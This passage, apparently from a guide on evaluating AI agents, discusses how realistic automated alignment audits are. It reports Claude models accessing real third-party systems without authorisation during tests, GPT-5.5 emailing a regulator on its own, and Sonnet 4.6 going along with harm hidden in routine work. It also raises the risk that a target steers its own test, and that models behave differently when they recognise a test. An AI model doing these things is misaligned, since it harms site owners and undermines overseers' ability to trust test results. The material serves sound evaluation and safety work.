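| Target | Petri to Dish | Petri to critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% to 21% | 10% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% to 2% | Not in this test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 3% | 2% to 7% |
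| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% to 3% | 1% to 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% to 3% | 14% to 23% |

Every figure rose, but among the Dish results only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Dish left the targets' stated awareness roughly unchanged. Critique refinement reduced it, though GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced suspicion beforehand. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. A judge looking for the audit can still identify it almost every time when the target is one of the newer models.

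The researchers also had the auditor recreate 50 ordinary coding sessions, starting from the real user's first message, and compared each with the original. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them did not help here. Because these scenarios came from real sessions, much of what makes the audits recognizable must lie in the simulated environment.

More realistic audits made Sonnet 4.6 look worse and GPT-5.5 look better. In ordinary audits, the harmful request was often obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. When the auditor placed the same kind of harm inside routine work, Sonnet 4.6 went along more often. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. In ordinary audits it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it could not reach a human, and the realistic audits seldom created that situation.

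### When the target helps write its own test

Critique refinement makes audits drift from their purpose, because the most realistic next message often doesn't test anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, the audits' faithfulness to their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other targets. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific aim of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The gains in realism held up among audits that had stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain them.

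This is a serious flaw when comparing targets. If each target criticises and selects the auditor's messages, each takes a different test, and GPT-5.5's is further from the intended test than the others. In a small trial on ten scenarios, faithfulness recovered when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic in GPT-5.5's test. An evaluator who wants to rank agents could use one critic for all of them, preferably from a company with no agent in the ranking.

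The method also means the test is no longer independent of the target model, which could steer it towards harmless questions if it wanted to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they did not investigate it in depth. The target model also both selects the most realistic messages and judges the realism of the result, which may inflate the win rates. The fall in stated awareness is more independent evidence because two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored it, although Opus 5 shares a developer with two of the targets.

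Whether to use computing on realism depends on the purpose of the test. The researchers used about as much computing as the refined audits needed to run ordinary audits with up to 235 auditor turns instead of 30, and selected the most concerning branch of each conversation. These branches contained more bad behaviour than the refined audits but were far less realistic. A team looking for faults should run more turns. It needs realism when it wants to rely on a good result, because an agent that behaves well in an obvious test may not do so elsewhere.

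### Live websites and closed environments

The most realistic way to test an agent that uses the web is to give it live internet access, but in 2026 such tests led to unwanted actions on other people's systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. An outside partner supplied the tests, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. The evaluator had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This differs from cases where a target mistakes real use for a test without being told that it is one. Evaluators should block internet access in the network itself, because a statement in the prompt does not prevent it.

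Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some runs that were also online, including one of the four incidents. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. An evaluator can't rely on its own settings to know whether a test was isolated, so before each evaluation it should try to reach the internet from inside the environment. It should also record all outgoing traffic.

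Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases from October in which Claude acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of those sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), another evaluator, UK AISI, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

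Evaluators should use a closed environment by default, at least for agents that can do more than read, even though closing the network makes some tests less realistic. The people who run a live website have not agreed to take part in the experiment, and resetting the test environment doesn't undo what the agent did to them. Realism suffers because copied websites go out of date, search engines are hard to copy at all, and an agent that finds most of the web missing has a strong hint that it is in a test.

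Replaying real conversations recovers some of that realism without live access. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model continues real conversations with identifying details removed. The model showed about as much awareness of being tested as it did in ordinary use. The shop could do the same with old refund conversations, stopping each one just before the agent's decision. After the new agent's first reply, though, the customer's original next message may no longer fit, and an auditor has to take over.

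The shop can test the refund agent without the live internet by running the agent's real scaffold on a disposable copy of a full-sized database, with a payment service in test mode and an email system that delivers nothing. It can then check whether the test resembles real use. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 2% of 500 test conversations and in 6% of 500 similar conversations from its real logs. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the shop would know that the test makes the agent look safer than it is, even if the agent never mentions being tested.
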